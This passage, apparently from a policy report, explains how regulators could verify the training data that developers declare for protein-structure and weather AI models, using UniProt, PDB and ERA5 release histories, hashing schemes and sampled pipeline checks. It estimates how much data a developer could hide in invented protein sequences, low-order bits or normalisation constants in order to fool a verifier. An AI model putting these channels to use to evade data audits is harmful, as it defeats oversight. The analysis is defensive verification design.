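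UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (June 2025) announced that UniProt would choose one or a few reference proteomes for each species. UniProtKB would then contain only the proteins from those proteomes, Swiss-Prot entries, and unreviewed entries with important extra evidence, such as a three-dimensional structure. UniProt expected 36% more reference proteomes but 43% fewer proteins.

Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues (2026), in *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt*, describe how the choice works. Software groups similar proteins within a species, then gives every proteome a score:

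score = 11,001 × m + 1,000 × p + 5,000 × (c − f) + 5,000 × r

Here m is 1 if a curator has chosen the proteome, and p is 1 if the software chose it previously. The value c measures how complete the proteome is, f how fragmented it is, and r how well it represents the species. The last three terms can add up to at most 11,000, so a curator's choice always takes priority. A new proteome can replace the software's previous choice only if it scores more than 0.2 higher on the combined quality measures. This keeps the selection fairly stable, and 98.09% of reference proteomes kept their status between releases 2025_04 and 2026_01. Because of these rules, the contents of a release depend on past choices and human judgement, which a verifier could not reconstruct from the genomes.

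UniProt planned to finish the removal in release 2026_01, but that release still had 203 million UniProtKB entries. Raposo and colleagues report that UniProtKB was restricted to reference proteomes and selected extras in 2026_02. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) examined the database on 20 January 2026, between the main rounds of removal. They found that 125.9 million entries had left UniProtKB during 2025 and that UniProt had marked 58.8 million of the remaining 200 million for removal. The process was still not quite complete in August, when they looked up 686 proteins from one marked family and found that 93 remained.

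The removals changed the mix of organisms as well as the total. UniProtKB was due to retain 62.5% of its proteins from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), 32.2% of its proteins from bacteria and 12.5% of its proteins from viruses, after both rounds and a smaller number of earlier removals. A regulator worried about models trained on viral proteins would therefore have reason to ask which release a developer used.

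UniRef changed much less. UniRef90 had 208,005,650 clusters in release 2025_03, according to UniProt (2025), and 188,848,220 in 2026_01, a fall of 9.2%. Many of the removed proteins had close relatives, so their clusters remained, and UniRef can also include sequences from UniParc. But the removals in 2026_02 could have altered the training data without reducing the number of clusters. A protein that moves from UniProtKB to UniParc drops to the bottom of the ranking for representatives, so a member with a different sequence may replace it as the cluster's representative.

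Record counts can also understate how much a dataset has changed, because additions and removals offset each other. The AlphaFold Database, a collection of predicted structures for UniProt proteins, grew from 214.7 to 241.1 million entries when its managers matched it to UniProt release 2025_03. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 65.7 million additions, 39.3 million removals, and changes to another 276,539 entries. For the protein developer, "UniRef50 from early 2026" would be too vague a declaration, and even a matching record count would be weak evidence that the data were the same.

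### Recovering removed sequences

The sequences removed from UniProtKB are still in UniParc. dkNET's *Resource Summary Report* (2026) states that UniParc identifiers are "never removed, changed or reassigned". Each record lists its source databases and shows whether the sequence is still active in each one. In release 2026_01, 70.5 million UniParc records were inactive, meaning no source database still listed them.

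A verifier could use UniParc's permanence as a coarse check. If a declared training sequence is missing from UniParc, it almost certainly did not come from UniProt. A match is weaker evidence that the sequence came from the declared release, because UniParc collects sequences from many databases and the sequence may never have been in that release.

UniParc cannot replace a lost release file either, because it doesn't preserve each protein's full annotation. Rebuilding UniRef50 2026_01 would also require knowing which sequence represented each cluster at the time. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder propose that UniProt publish a machine-readable list for each release of what happened to every entry, so that scientists can reproduce old studies. The lists would also help a verifier explain why a developer's older copy differs from the current one.

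### Who can add records, and what curators check

A public archive's independence from the developer depends on its submission process. Any researcher who has determined a structure by experiment can deposit it in the PDB through OneDep, an online system. Software checks the format against the mmCIF dictionary, which sets permitted ranges and vocabularies for many fields. wwPDB also validates the structure, and its curators process the entry before release. The depositor can later replace the coordinates but cannot change the experimental data behind them.

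UniProt imports most of its sequences automatically. Researchers submit genomes to an international group of DNA databases, often with their own predictions of the encoded proteins. UniProt imports these predictions, along with proteomes from genome annotation projects such as Ensembl and RefSeq. In *UniProt*, Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe filters that exclude redundant or low-quality proteomes. The newer selection method also excludes most genomes assembled from environmental samples, but researchers can ask UniProt to make a particular proteome a reference proteome.

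None of these checks establishes that every sequence belongs to a real protein. Even in Swiss-Prot, 21.2% of entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, while for 66.9% its existence is inferred from similarity to known proteins. A developer could in principle submit invented sequences that encode other data, and filters for completeness and redundancy were not designed to catch that.

Such a channel has limited capacity. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each position in a sequence can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. UniRef90 has 66.4 billion positions, so it could hold at most about 36 gigabytes of hidden data if every sequence were fake. A developer that had planted 0.1% of the data could hide at most about 36 megabytes, which is far too little to train a general-purpose chatbot but might be enough to teach a model one narrow behaviour.

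Free text is a more obvious route. PDB entries have titles, descriptions of the molecules and notes on how researchers grew their crystals. Swiss-Prot curators write summaries of each protein's function in ordinary English. Outside scientists can also contribute. They had made 3,967 submissions by release 2024_04, and a curator had reviewed each one.

Bateman and colleagues report that ProtNLM, a Google language model, has supplied names for more than 28 million proteins in UniProt that were previously "uncharacterized". A developer that trains on those names is training partly on another model's output, even though all the data came from a public archive.

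Annotation also makes up most of a full entry. DDBJ lists the complete Swiss-Prot text file at 660 megabytes compressed, and the file with little besides sequences at 89 megabytes. A commitment to whole Swiss-Prot entries therefore covers a lot of scientific English. This weakens the case for the exemption, which assumes that the model is trained only on biological data.

Annotations also change much more often than sequences. In Swiss-Prot release 2026_04, issued in November, UniProt (2026) added 332 sequences, updated 25, and revised the annotations of 506,048 entries, or 88% of the total. If a developer had hashed whole entries from the previous release, at most one in eight hashes would match the new release, whereas nearly all hashes of the sequences alone would match.

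### What to hash in each archive

The developer should commit to two roots. The first covers the archive's published files, decompressed but otherwise unchanged, and ties the declaration to an official release. The second covers canonical records containing only the fields the model needs, and the training software should read only these records. The table lists suggested contents for them.

| Source | Version to declare | Fields in each canonical record | Fields to leave out |
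|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | An annual snapshot, in mmCIF format | 12-character code, major version, chain sequences, chemical components, atom names and coordinates | Titles, authors, citations, notes |
| UniRef | A numbered release | Cluster identifier and representative sequence | Cluster name, number of members, name of organism group |
| UniProtKB | A numbered release | Accession code and sequence | Protein names, function summaries, references |
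| UniParc | A numbered release | UniParc identifier and sequence | Source-database history |

Using the 12-character PDB code from the start keeps the records stable when the main archive changes in 2027. The records must also include the major version, because the code alone does not identify the coordinates. The canonical form should copy each coordinate's decimal digits as they appear in the file, so that programs cannot round them differently.

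A typical UniRef50 record has a header such as "Cytochrome c n=33 Tax=Eukaryota", where 33 is the number of proteins in the cluster. When another protein joins the cluster, the header changes and so does the hash of the record, even if the sequence is identical. The cluster name is also a problem because it is free text. Leaving the header out of the record solves both problems and doesn't affect an ordinary protein language model, because it trains on the sequence.

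For some models, the commitment has to cover more data. A developer that filters structures by release date or experimental resolution has to include those values, preferably as dates and numbers in a fixed format. A developer that samples different members of each UniRef cluster has to commit to the membership list. If a model uses the organism as an input, a numerical code is safer than a name. A developer that wants to train on written annotations should put them under a separate root, so that the regulator can decide whether a model that learns from English text still qualifies for the exemption.

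These roots are quick to compute. At 500 megabytes a second, a modest speed for SHA-256 on current hardware, the January 2026 PDB snapshot would take about 53 minutes to hash, and all the sequences in UniRef90 just over two minutes. The data would have to be stored for much longer. Older releases are less likely to contain planted records but may be harder to obtain. Regulators could deal with both problems by naming one eligible UniProt release each year and having several institutions download, hash and store it as soon as it appears.

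## How ERA5 changes and what can be hashed

ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, has no annual snapshots like the PDB's or numbered releases like UniProt's. Its producer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), adds a day of data every day and later replaces the most recent months with final versions. Most users download only part of the dataset, in a format they choose, so two developers who both trained on "ERA5 from 1979 to 2023" may not have a single identical file.

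### What a reanalysis contains

Weather stations, satellites, balloons and ships leave large gaps in the record, which a reanalysis fills using a forecasting model. As ECMWF explains, every 12 hours the software compares a previous forecast with new observations and combines them into a best estimate of the atmosphere, from which the next forecast starts. Weather services do the same every day, but a reanalysis can include observations that arrived late and improved versions of old ones. ERA5 also uses a single version of the model throughout, the one ECMWF ran for its ordinary forecasts in 2016.

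The result is a complete set of maps for every hour since January 1940. The grid points are about 31 km apart, with 137 levels from the ground to about 80 km up. The maps include temperature, wind and humidity at each level, and surface quantities such as rainfall and snow depth. Ten parallel estimates at lower resolution give an idea of the uncertainty. The dataset takes up about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes), according to *arco-era5*, the guide to a copy hosted by Google.

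An AI weather model learns by predicting the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, so it needs a long series of complete maps. ERA5 provides decades of them for free. *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5* (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025) lists Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet among the models trained entirely on ERA5. ECMWF also uses ERA5 for the first stage of training its own AI forecasting system. By June 2026, ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) reported that most current AI weather models had learned from the dataset.

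ERA5 suits an exemption better than the protein archives in two respects. Its fields contain numbers and no free text, and outsiders cannot deposit records in it. Outsiders can supply observations, but ECMWF's model computes every published value, so a developer would find it very hard to plant chosen data in the archive. The greater risk is that the developer trains on an altered copy.

### From preliminary to final data

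ECMWF first publishes each day's data about five days later, under the name ERA5T. Two to three months after that, it overwrites the preliminary data in the Climate Data Store, its public download service, with the final version. The values usually stay the same, but ECMWF marks preliminary data with the code 0005 in the file header and final data with 0001. The preliminary and final files therefore have different hashes even when all their values are identical.

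The verifier can at least use the code to identify which version a developer used. This has been harder with NetCDF, a file format that many climate scientists prefer. In the old Climate Data Store, which ECMWF shut down in September 2024, a NetCDF download that contained only preliminary or only final data had no label showing which it was.

Once ECMWF has overwritten a month, the preliminary version is hard to find. The German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) keeps a large copy of ERA5 but deletes the preliminary files when the final ones arrive, according to its *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*. A British archive keeps the preliminary files for six months, which gives about three months of overlap with the final ones, according to the catalogue entry by ECMWF (2021). A verifier that examines a model a year after training would probably not find the preliminary files at either archive.

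### The snow-depth corrections

The preliminary and final values have differed substantially twice, both times because of faulty snow measurements. In autumn 2021, ERA5T used anomalous snow depths from stations in Central Asia. ECMWF reported in *Final validated ERA5 product to differ from ERA5T for Sep-Dec 2021* (2021) that the correction mainly affected snow, soil moisture and near-surface conditions in a few small areas, but that most quantities would change slightly worldwide. The two versions differ from 1 September to 13 December.

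A local error spreads because the software fits the whole atmosphere to all the observations together, and each forecast starts from the previous estimate. A small change in one place can shift a weather front somewhere else. Ahsbahs, Thøgersen and Sørensen (2021) measured the effect in *2021 Sep-Nov Wind Speed Differences*, written for the Danish wind-energy software company EMD International. Monthly average winds 100 metres above the ground differed by less than 0.1 metres per second (m/s) in most of the world, but some differences at single hours exceeded 15 m/s. In one case, air pressure over the western Mediterranean differed by up to 300 pascals.

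The second correction concerned snow in the Alps and affected July to October 2024. *2024 Jul-Oct Wind Speed and Solar Radiation Differences* (Thøgersen, Sørensen and Ahsbahs, 2024) compared the two versions for July at 1,000 random places around the world and 765 in the Alpine region. Monthly average winds again differed by about 0.1 m/s or less at most sites. The largest difference in a single hour was 13.3 m/s, at one of the random sites. In the Alps, the correction also changed the monthly average temperature, by as much as 4 °C at one site.

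These episodes cover about 227 days, or 0.7% of the record from 1940 to 2025. A weather model trained on the preliminary data would probably perform about as well as one trained on the final data. But almost no hash from those months would match, and a developer could blame the corrections for changes it had made itself. The simplest rule is to exempt only runs on final data. Developers would lose very little by waiting three months to add new data to a record of more than 80 years.

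### ERA5.1 and the early years

Even in the final version, "ERA5" can refer to either of two datasets for the years 2000 to 2006. The original data for those years are too cold in the lower stratosphere, the layer above most weather, so ECMWF reran them and published the result as ERA5.1, without withdrawing the original. The two are very similar at lower altitudes, according to Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, but their hashes would still differ.

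Institutions have handled the rerun differently. DKRZ keeps ERA5.1 in a separate directory, while terrabyte, a German computing platform, substitutes it for ERA5 in those years. The Climate Data Store's ordinary download disks have only the original. A developer that used terrabyte's copy could honestly declare ERA5 but still fail a comparison with the Climate Data Store for seven years of data.

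The early decades have changed too. ECMWF first released a preliminary extension for 1950 to 1978, in which tropical cyclones were too intense. It then produced a new version that goes back to 1940 and planned to withdraw the old one. A model trained on the preliminary extension may therefore have learned from data that the public can no longer download.

### Why users rarely have identical files

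Most developers don't need all 5 petabytes, so they order only the variables, heights, regions and years they want, and the service assembles files for each request. If one developer orders one file for each month of data and another orders one for each year, they can receive the same numbers in files with different hashes.

The files also vary by format. ECMWF's archive uses GRIB, a compact format for weather data that divides a dataset into messages. Each message normally holds one field, such as the temperature at one height and one hour. NetCDF can hold many fields and their descriptions in one file. Zarr, which is popular for AI training, splits large arrays into small compressed chunks that many machines can read at once. Changing the chunk size changes every file, even though the data stay the same.

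Conversion often involves small editorial decisions as well. When ECMWF prepares its own Zarr copy, it renames the coordinates, writes longitudes from −180 to +180 degrees and removes several labels. For quantities that accumulate over an hour, such as rainfall, it skips dates with fewer than 24 hourly values, including 1 January 1940.

Regridding changes the numbers themselves. The original grid has fewer points per row near the poles, and ECMWF stores some quantities as the coefficients of mathematical waves instead of values at points. The Climate Data Store converts all of this to a regular grid, with a point every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude for most quantities. A simple method estimates the value at a new point from its neighbours:

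T = (1 − w) × T₁ + w × T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are the values at two neighbouring points and w is how far the new point lies along the line between them. If the neighbours are at 10 °C and 12 °C and the new point is a quarter of the way along, the estimate is 10.5 °C. A program that copies the nearest value would give 10 °C. Even two programs that use the same formula may round differently in the last digit.

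### Missing checksums

The Climate Data Store does not appear to publish checksums for ERA5 downloads. In a post on ECMWF's forum, *Efficient way to verify that local data matches data on CDS?*, Peter asked for a checksum or version label for each request, because the same request can return different data after a correction or a change of format. Peter's only way to check a local copy was to download everything again.

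ERA5 has digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that scientists use to cite papers and datasets, but they identify a product that keeps growing. ECMWF uses a single DOI for the complete ERA5 and ERA5.1, and DKRZ's recommended citation for preliminary data has the same DOI. A DOI in a declaration would therefore leave the verifier unsure which data the developer had used.

Other scientific archives offer more support for verifying files by hash. ISIMIP, a project that compares models of climate impacts, lets users look up a file by its SHA-512 hash. *Using Checksums to Verify Downloads with Machine-to-Machine* (Robinson, 2025) describes the checksums that the US Geological Survey supplies through its download service. ECMWF would find this harder for files it assembles on request, but it could publish a hash for each underlying field.

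### Hashing messages, numbers or a frozen copy

Until it does, the developer and the verifier have to choose what to hash themselves. There are three main candidates:

| What to hash | Main advantage | What changes the hash |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRIB messages | Closest to ECMWF's archive | Any change to a header or to the GRIB encoding |
| Decoded numbers in canonical form | Format, compression and chunking don't matter | Regridding or different rounding |
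| Files of a frozen cloud copy | Both sides can download the same bytes | Updates or new chunking |

GRIB messages make convenient records for a Merkle tree because each one normally contains a single field. The verifier can fetch a message from ECMWF's archive and compare its hash directly. However, downloads from the full archive are slow. Few developers train on GRIB directly, so the verifier would also have to check the conversion to the training format. FOSDEM's *Partly Cloudy with a Chance of Zarr* outlines software ECMWF is developing to present GRIB data to programs as a Zarr dataset. A developer could then train on the Zarr view and still commit to hashes of the original GRIB messages.

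**Decoded numbers** are more practical to hash when developers have copies in different formats. Each canonical record could contain the variable's numerical code, the height, the date and hour, the grid, and the values as 32-bit numbers in a fixed order. The rules would also have to specify how to write missing values. Without the header code that distinguishes preliminary from final data, the two would have the same hash whenever their values agreed.

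The two sides must decode the numbers in exactly the same way, though. In its simplest form, GRIB stores a whole number X for each point, and software recovers the value as

value = (R + X × 2ᴱ) / 10ᴰ,

where R, E and D are constants for the whole field. Programs that calculate this with different precision may disagree in the last digit. Rounding the results before hashing would remove most of these disagreements but not all, since a field has about a million values and some will fall on either side of a rounding boundary. It is safer to prescribe the decoding software, or to hash the whole numbers and constants before decoding. Regridding should be part of the declared preparation software unless everyone starts from the same regridded copy.

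Accepting values that are only very close to the originals would give a developer a lot of room to hide data, which exact hashes rule out. Earthmover's *Icechunk ERA5*, a public cloud copy, has 35 surface variables and 8 others at 13 heights, which makes 139 fields an hour. Each field has 1,038,240 points on a 0.25-degree grid. At four bytes per value, the years 1940 to 2025 come to about 435 terabytes before compression. If the verifier ignored the last bit of every 32-bit value, the developer could store about 14 terabytes of other material there, enough for a very large collection of text.

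A frozen cloud copy avoids most decoding and regridding problems because the developer and the verifier start from the same files. Several cloud copies exist, but most keep changing.

- Google Research's *arco-era5* describes a cloud archive with the raw files, a Zarr version on the original grid and another version prepared for machine learning. Google adds data every month after a three-month delay, which keeps preliminary data out. It also publishes the conversion code, so a verifier can try to reproduce the result. Google's storage service uses checksums too, but Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* refers to CRC32C and MD5. CRC32C is even weaker than MD5, so the verifier would have to compute SHA-256 hashes itself.
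- ECMWF's own Zarr service covers only some of the variables. It added data at different heights on 7 August 2026, according to ECMWF's *New dataset published in CDS* (2026). When ECMWF announced direct access to the service, it called this a beta and reserved the right to close it at any moment, which makes the copy a poor long-term reference.
- Earthmover's copy uses Icechunk, software that adds a version history to Zarr. A developer can name the version it used even after one of the quarterly updates. Earthmover reports that the values are identical, bit for bit, to ECMWF's NetCDF files. It also stores the same data in two chunk layouts, so the declaration has to say which one the hash covers.
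- The Anemoi dataset, from ECMWF and several national weather services, is the easiest to freeze. It covers 1979 to 2023 on a grid of about 1 degree, and its file name includes a version number, v8. Chantry and colleagues give its size as about half a terabyte, in more than 65,000 files.

At 500 megabytes a second, hashing the Anemoi dataset would take about 17 minutes, so several institutions could easily keep and check their own copies. But its grid is much coarser than the 0.25-degree data that a leading weather model's developer would want. Hashing Earthmover's selection would take about ten days on one processor, or 12 hours on twenty in parallel. A membership proof for one of the selection's 105 million fields would need at most 27 hashes.

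A frozen copy still has to match ECMWF's data. The verifier could download random fields from the Climate Data Store and compare them with the copy. The 4,600 checks calculated earlier for a 0.1% fault would require downloading only 19 gigabytes before compression, though the service may take some time to fill so many separate requests. A root signed by ECMWF or several independent institutions would also cover faults too rare to find by sampling.

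For a full-resolution weather model, the most practical commitment would again have one root for the files of a frozen copy and another for the decoded fields in canonical form. The declaration should also give the last date covered, confirm that all the data are final, and state whether the data for 2000 to 2006 come from ERA5 or ERA5.1.

### Preparing for ERA6

Regulators will soon need to add ERA5's successor, ERA6, to the list. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, describes a dataset with a 14 km grid, a newer forecasting model and an ocean component. ECMWF expects to publish the first parts, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. All the data will be in the newer GRIB2 format, whereas ERA5 mixes GRIB1 and GRIB2.

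ERA5 hashes will not match ERA6 data, because the new model will recalculate the whole record. The frozen ERA5 copies will remain usable but gradually become outdated. ECMWF plans to replace the preliminary ERA5T updates with ERA6 once it has published enough of the new data, and developers will want ERA6's finer grid. With points 14 km apart instead of 31 km, each field will have almost five times as many values, so a comparable selection will need about five times as much storage and computation to hash.

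ECMWF is producing ERA6 in parallel ten-year streams and will eventually extend the record back to at least 1950. Each stream takes slightly more than a year to produce. A regulator could approve a separate root for each stream as ECMWF publishes it, and let developers combine these with an approved ERA5 root for the earlier decades. Waiting for the complete dataset would keep developers on ERA5 for years.

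## From committed files to training examples

Even if the developer of the protein language model has committed to the right copy of UniRef50, the data the model receives will not match the committed hash. If the preparation software numbers the 20 amino acids alphabetically by their one-letter codes, the sequence MKT becomes 11, 9, 17, which has a different hash, and each later step changes the bytes again. To connect the committed file to the training examples, the verifier has to check the software that converts the file into those examples.

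For a protein language model, the verifier can easily check this step by rerunning the software on all 60 million sequences, which takes little compute. Models that predict protein structures or weather need more data preparation, some of which takes a lot of compute or is hard to repeat exactly.

### Preparing data for a structure predictor

AlphaFold, a series of programs from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Several groups have built open versions of the latest published generation, AlphaFold 3. One of them, the non-profit OpenFold consortium, publishes its preparation scripts, and OpenFold's guide to them sets out four main steps:

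1. The software reads each structure's mmCIF file, removes water, hydrogen atoms and clashing chains, and adds entries for atoms that the experiment failed to locate. It saves the result as arrays of numbers.
2. For each protein chain, it searches several sequence databases for related proteins and lines them up position by position. The resulting alignment helps the model work out which parts of the protein evolved together and so probably touch.
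3. It drops structures that the PDB released after a cut-off date, or whose resolution is worse than 9 ångströms (Å; 1 Å is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). It also groups similar chains, so that heavily studied proteins don't dominate the training.
4. It looks for templates, which are known structures of related proteins that the model can use as a guide.

The alignments add a great deal of data from outside the PDB. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, which introduced AlphaFold2, lists a copy of the PDB from 28 August 2019 and four sequence databases: UniRef90, Uniclust30, MGnify and BFD. The developers assembled BFD from about 2.2 billion sequences, including some from soil and marine samples. A declaration that named only the PDB would omit most of the model's input sequences, so the developer needs a separate root for each database.

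The filters need exact definitions too. *SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, and *TerraBind* (2026) both describe models trained on PDB structures up to the end of September 2021. SeedFold's developers kept 180,540 structures. TerraBind's developers kept 167,588 because they excluded structures containing DNA or RNA, among other things. The snapshot also matters, because a corrected entry keeps its code. A developer that applies a 2021 cut-off to the January 2026 snapshot will therefore get some corrected coordinates that depositors submitted after 2021.

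During training, the software also crops large structures, because they don't fit in a chip's memory. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that AlphaFold 3 began with crops of 384 tokens and later used 640 and 768. A token is one amino acid, one unit of DNA or RNA, or one atom of a smaller molecule. Some crops follow the chain, and others take what lies near a chosen point. *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026) reports a mix of 20% along the chain, 40% around a point and 40% around a point where two chains meet. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) blend the two methods and pick the blend at random for each example.

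One structure can yield more crops than the developer can practically store and hash. The developer can instead commit to the uncropped records and derive each crop from the run's seed, as it does for the random order of the examples.

### Preparing data for a weather model

Preparing data for weather models takes fewer steps. The developer chooses variables, heights and time steps from ERA5, regrids the data if necessary, and rescales the values. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a dataset with 37 heights. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) uses seven surface variables and five others at each of 13 heights, or 72 in all, and its dataset takes up 39.5 terabytes.

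*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) presents ATLAS, a model trained on 75 variables at six-hour intervals from 1980 to 2019. The training data covers 58,440 time steps and contains about 4.4 million fields, which take up about 18 terabytes at four bytes per value on the 0.25-degree grid.

The software rescales the data because raw values differ greatly in size. Air pressure at the surface is around 100,000 pascals, while a kilogram of air holds only a few grams of water vapour. For each field, ATLAS's software computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training years, and replaces every value x with

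z = (x − μ) / σ.

Developers can normalise a reading by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean temperature at some height is 280 kelvin and the standard deviation is 10, a reading of 285 becomes 0.5. FourCastNet 3's developers rescale humidity by its minimum and maximum instead. They also treat the mean wind as zero, so that rescaling doesn't change the wind's direction.

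Because of μ and σ, every training example depends on the whole dataset as well as on its own source fields. Sometimes it also depends on years outside the training period. The model in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) uses data from 1970 to 2022, but its developers normalised them with averages from 1950 to 2014. A commitment that began in 1970 would leave out 20 years of data that affected every example. *Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) adds an adjustment based on an average across all the variables, so dropping one variable changes the scale of the others.

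### Committing to the program and its output

The developer can deal with all this by committing to the preparation as well as the source data. Before training, it logs four hashes:

- the root of the source records, or one root for each database
- the hash of the preparation program, including its settings and seeds
- the hash of the program's environment, meaning the operating system and every library, which developers routinely package as a single file called a container image
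- the root of the processed records

The verifier reads the program to check that it only selects, cuts and encodes. It then runs the program on its own copy of the source data and compares the result with the fourth hash. The program's size also needs a limit, because a program can contain data.

A verifier needs the program itself, because a written description may not match what the program did. In its technical report on OpenFold3-preview2, OpenFold lists mistakes in the previous version, including a missing filter for poor templates. A verifier that wrote its own software from the published method would have included the filter and produced different templates from the ones the model used.

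Naming a download script is better but still incomplete. *General Multimodal Protein Design* identifies its dataset by a script from an exact version of another project's code. That fixes the script, but the files it downloads could still change.

For weather data, the verifier can repeat all the processing. Reading ATLAS's 18 terabytes at 500 megabytes a second would take about ten hours, and the arithmetic requires little computation. Protein alignments require much more. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) published more than 16 million of them in *OpenProteinSet*, which took over four million hours of computation. A verifier with 1,000 machines would need more than five months to repeat that work.

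### A sampled check with numbers

Suppose a developer commits to 16 million alignments and has falsified 0.1% of them, or 16,000. By the earlier sampling formula, 4,600 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one falsified alignment. Each check has four steps.

1. After the developer has logged its hashes, the verifier picks a random number, say 9,204,117.
2. The developer supplies alignment 9,204,117, a membership proof of at most 24 hashes (768 bytes), and a list of the source records behind it. An average alignment in the main part of OpenProteinSet has 940 sequences.
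3. The verifier looks up those sequences in its own copy of the databases. When it removes the gaps from a row of the alignment, it should be left with an unbroken stretch of the source sequence.
4. The verifier reruns the search for that one protein, hashes the new alignment and compares it with the committed one.

OpenProteinSet's alignments took about 15 minutes each on average, so 4,600 searches would take 1,150 hours, or half a day on 100 machines. The third step needs only about 4.3 million lookups, few enough that it could be extended to a far larger sample.

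The third step is useful even when the fourth fails. If the new search returns 938 sequences instead of 940, the hashes will differ completely, but the verifier still knows that every row came from a declared database, which is most of what it wants to know. The developer could not have inserted computer code, although it could have chosen the rows selectively.

Sampling from the output can't reveal source records that the developer left out. To check for omissions, the verifier picks random records from the source and asks the developer to produce, for each one, either the corresponding output or the filter rule that excluded it.

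### Steps that do not repeat exactly

Operations that process one record at a time are usually exactly reproducible. Filtering by date, selecting variables and converting letters to numbers always give the same output. Subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation should also give identical bits on any standard processor, as long as the program uses the same precision and order of operations.

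Sums over many values are less reliable because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A program that divides a long sum among many processors may combine the parts in a different order each time. The mean of a single ATLAS variable involves about 61 billion values, so two runs could easily disagree in the last digits without any tampering, and every normalised field would then have a different hash.

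The simplest solution is for the developer to commit to the means and standard deviations as a small file, which the preparation program then reads. The verifier recomputes them and accepts tiny differences. ATLAS's developers also computed separate statistics for the changes the model learns to predict, but the total is still only about 300 numbers, or 1.2 kilobytes, so nobody could hide much in their last digits.

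This tolerance would be riskier for the model in *Forecast error diagnostics*, whose developers normalised most variables separately at every point on the map. With 75 variables on a 0.25-degree grid, there would be 156 million normalisation constants, and one free byte in each would leave room for 156 megabytes of data. The program should then add the values in a fixed order or use a summation method whose result doesn't depend on order. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, mentions such methods as an established technique in scientific computing.

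Search and clustering tools can give inconsistent results in borderline cases. *qiime feature-classifier extract-reads successfully extracts different number of reads each time* describes a genetics program that kept returning slightly different numbers of sequences from the same input. The support team reproduced the problem and traced it to matches lying exactly at the similarity threshold. The main tools that protein developers use, MMseqs2, HHblits and jackhmmer, may or may not have the same problem. A regulator should test them on several machines before requiring their outputs to match exactly.

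Uniclust, like UniRef, combines yearly rebuilds with smaller updates (Mirdita, von den Driesch et al., *Uniclust databases of clustered and deeply annotated protein sequences and alignments*, 2016). A full rebuild took five days on ten machines and would not reproduce a release made through these updates. Uniclust offers its releases as dated archives, so the verifier can hash the right archive instead of rebuilding the release.

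Software libraries can also add data to the training examples. OpenFold's guide warns that Biotite, the library that reads the structures, has a built-in copy of the PDB's dictionary of chemical components. Updating the library can therefore change the training data even if the PDB snapshot stays the same. OpenFold recommends supplying the dictionary that matches the snapshot, and the developer should commit to that file too. Many pipelines also use the chemistry program RDKit to generate a starting shape for each small molecule. RDKit begins from random positions, so the commitment should include its random seed.

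### Publishing the processed data

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training on processed data that someone has already published. The verifier then hashes the published files and does not need to repeat the searches that produced them.

OpenProteinSet is the best-known example. DeepMind never released the alignments it used for AlphaFold2, so Ahdritz and colleagues built a replacement. It covers about 140,000 distinct protein chains from the PDB and 16 million clusters from Uniclust30. They also recorded the date they downloaded each database, the versions of the search tools and the options they changed. When they retrained AlphaFold2 on this set, it scored 73.8 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 74.6 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. Developers required to use a public set of alignments would therefore lose little accuracy.

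Someone still has to check that the published set matches its description, but an independent institution can run the sampled check once on behalf of all developers who use the set. MIT CSAIL's *Boltz-1 Training Data* makes this easier by including both the raw alignments and the processed versions, so outsiders can test the processing step. ECMWF's Anemoi dataset has a similar role for weather, and its licence allows anyone to host a copy.

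Published datasets usually still need some processing before training. For example, OpenFold's instructions for using OpenProteinSet require users to process the data further and generate extra files. These steps are short, and the verifier can rerun them in full.

The published files may also differ from the ones the developer used. OpenFold's technical report says that a faulty mathematics library on AMD chips produced predicted RNA structures with worse chemistry. The team discovered this only after training OpenFold3-preview2 on those structures, and then published a corrected set. This was good scientific practice, but if OpenFold had declared the public set as its training data, it would have failed the check despite acting honestly. Developers should therefore hash the files before training and keep the originals, even if they turn out to be faulty.

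### Structures predicted by an earlier model

An earlier version of OpenFold3 predicted the RNA structures in that example. Model-generated data like these are the hardest case for the exemption. Many protein models are trained partly on structures that another model predicted, so even an honest developer often could not claim to have "trained only on the Protein Data Bank".

AlphaFold2's developers popularized the practice. They first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences from Uniclust30. They kept the highest-confidence predictions, then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and PDB structures. This self-distillation considerably improved accuracy. Distillation from a different model works the same way.

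Open models of 2025 and 2026 use far more predicted data. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduces OpenDDE, whose developers changed the data mixture from stage to stage. In *Boltz-2* (2025), Passaro, Corso and colleagues combined experimental structures with predictions from two earlier models. *SimpleFold*, *IntFold* and *La-Proteina* (all 2025) describe other mixtures. The table shows what these and other developers declare.

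| Model | Experimental structures | Predicted structures |
|---|---|---|
| SeedFold | 180,540 from the PDB | 26.4 million from AlphaFold2, supplying half of the training samples |
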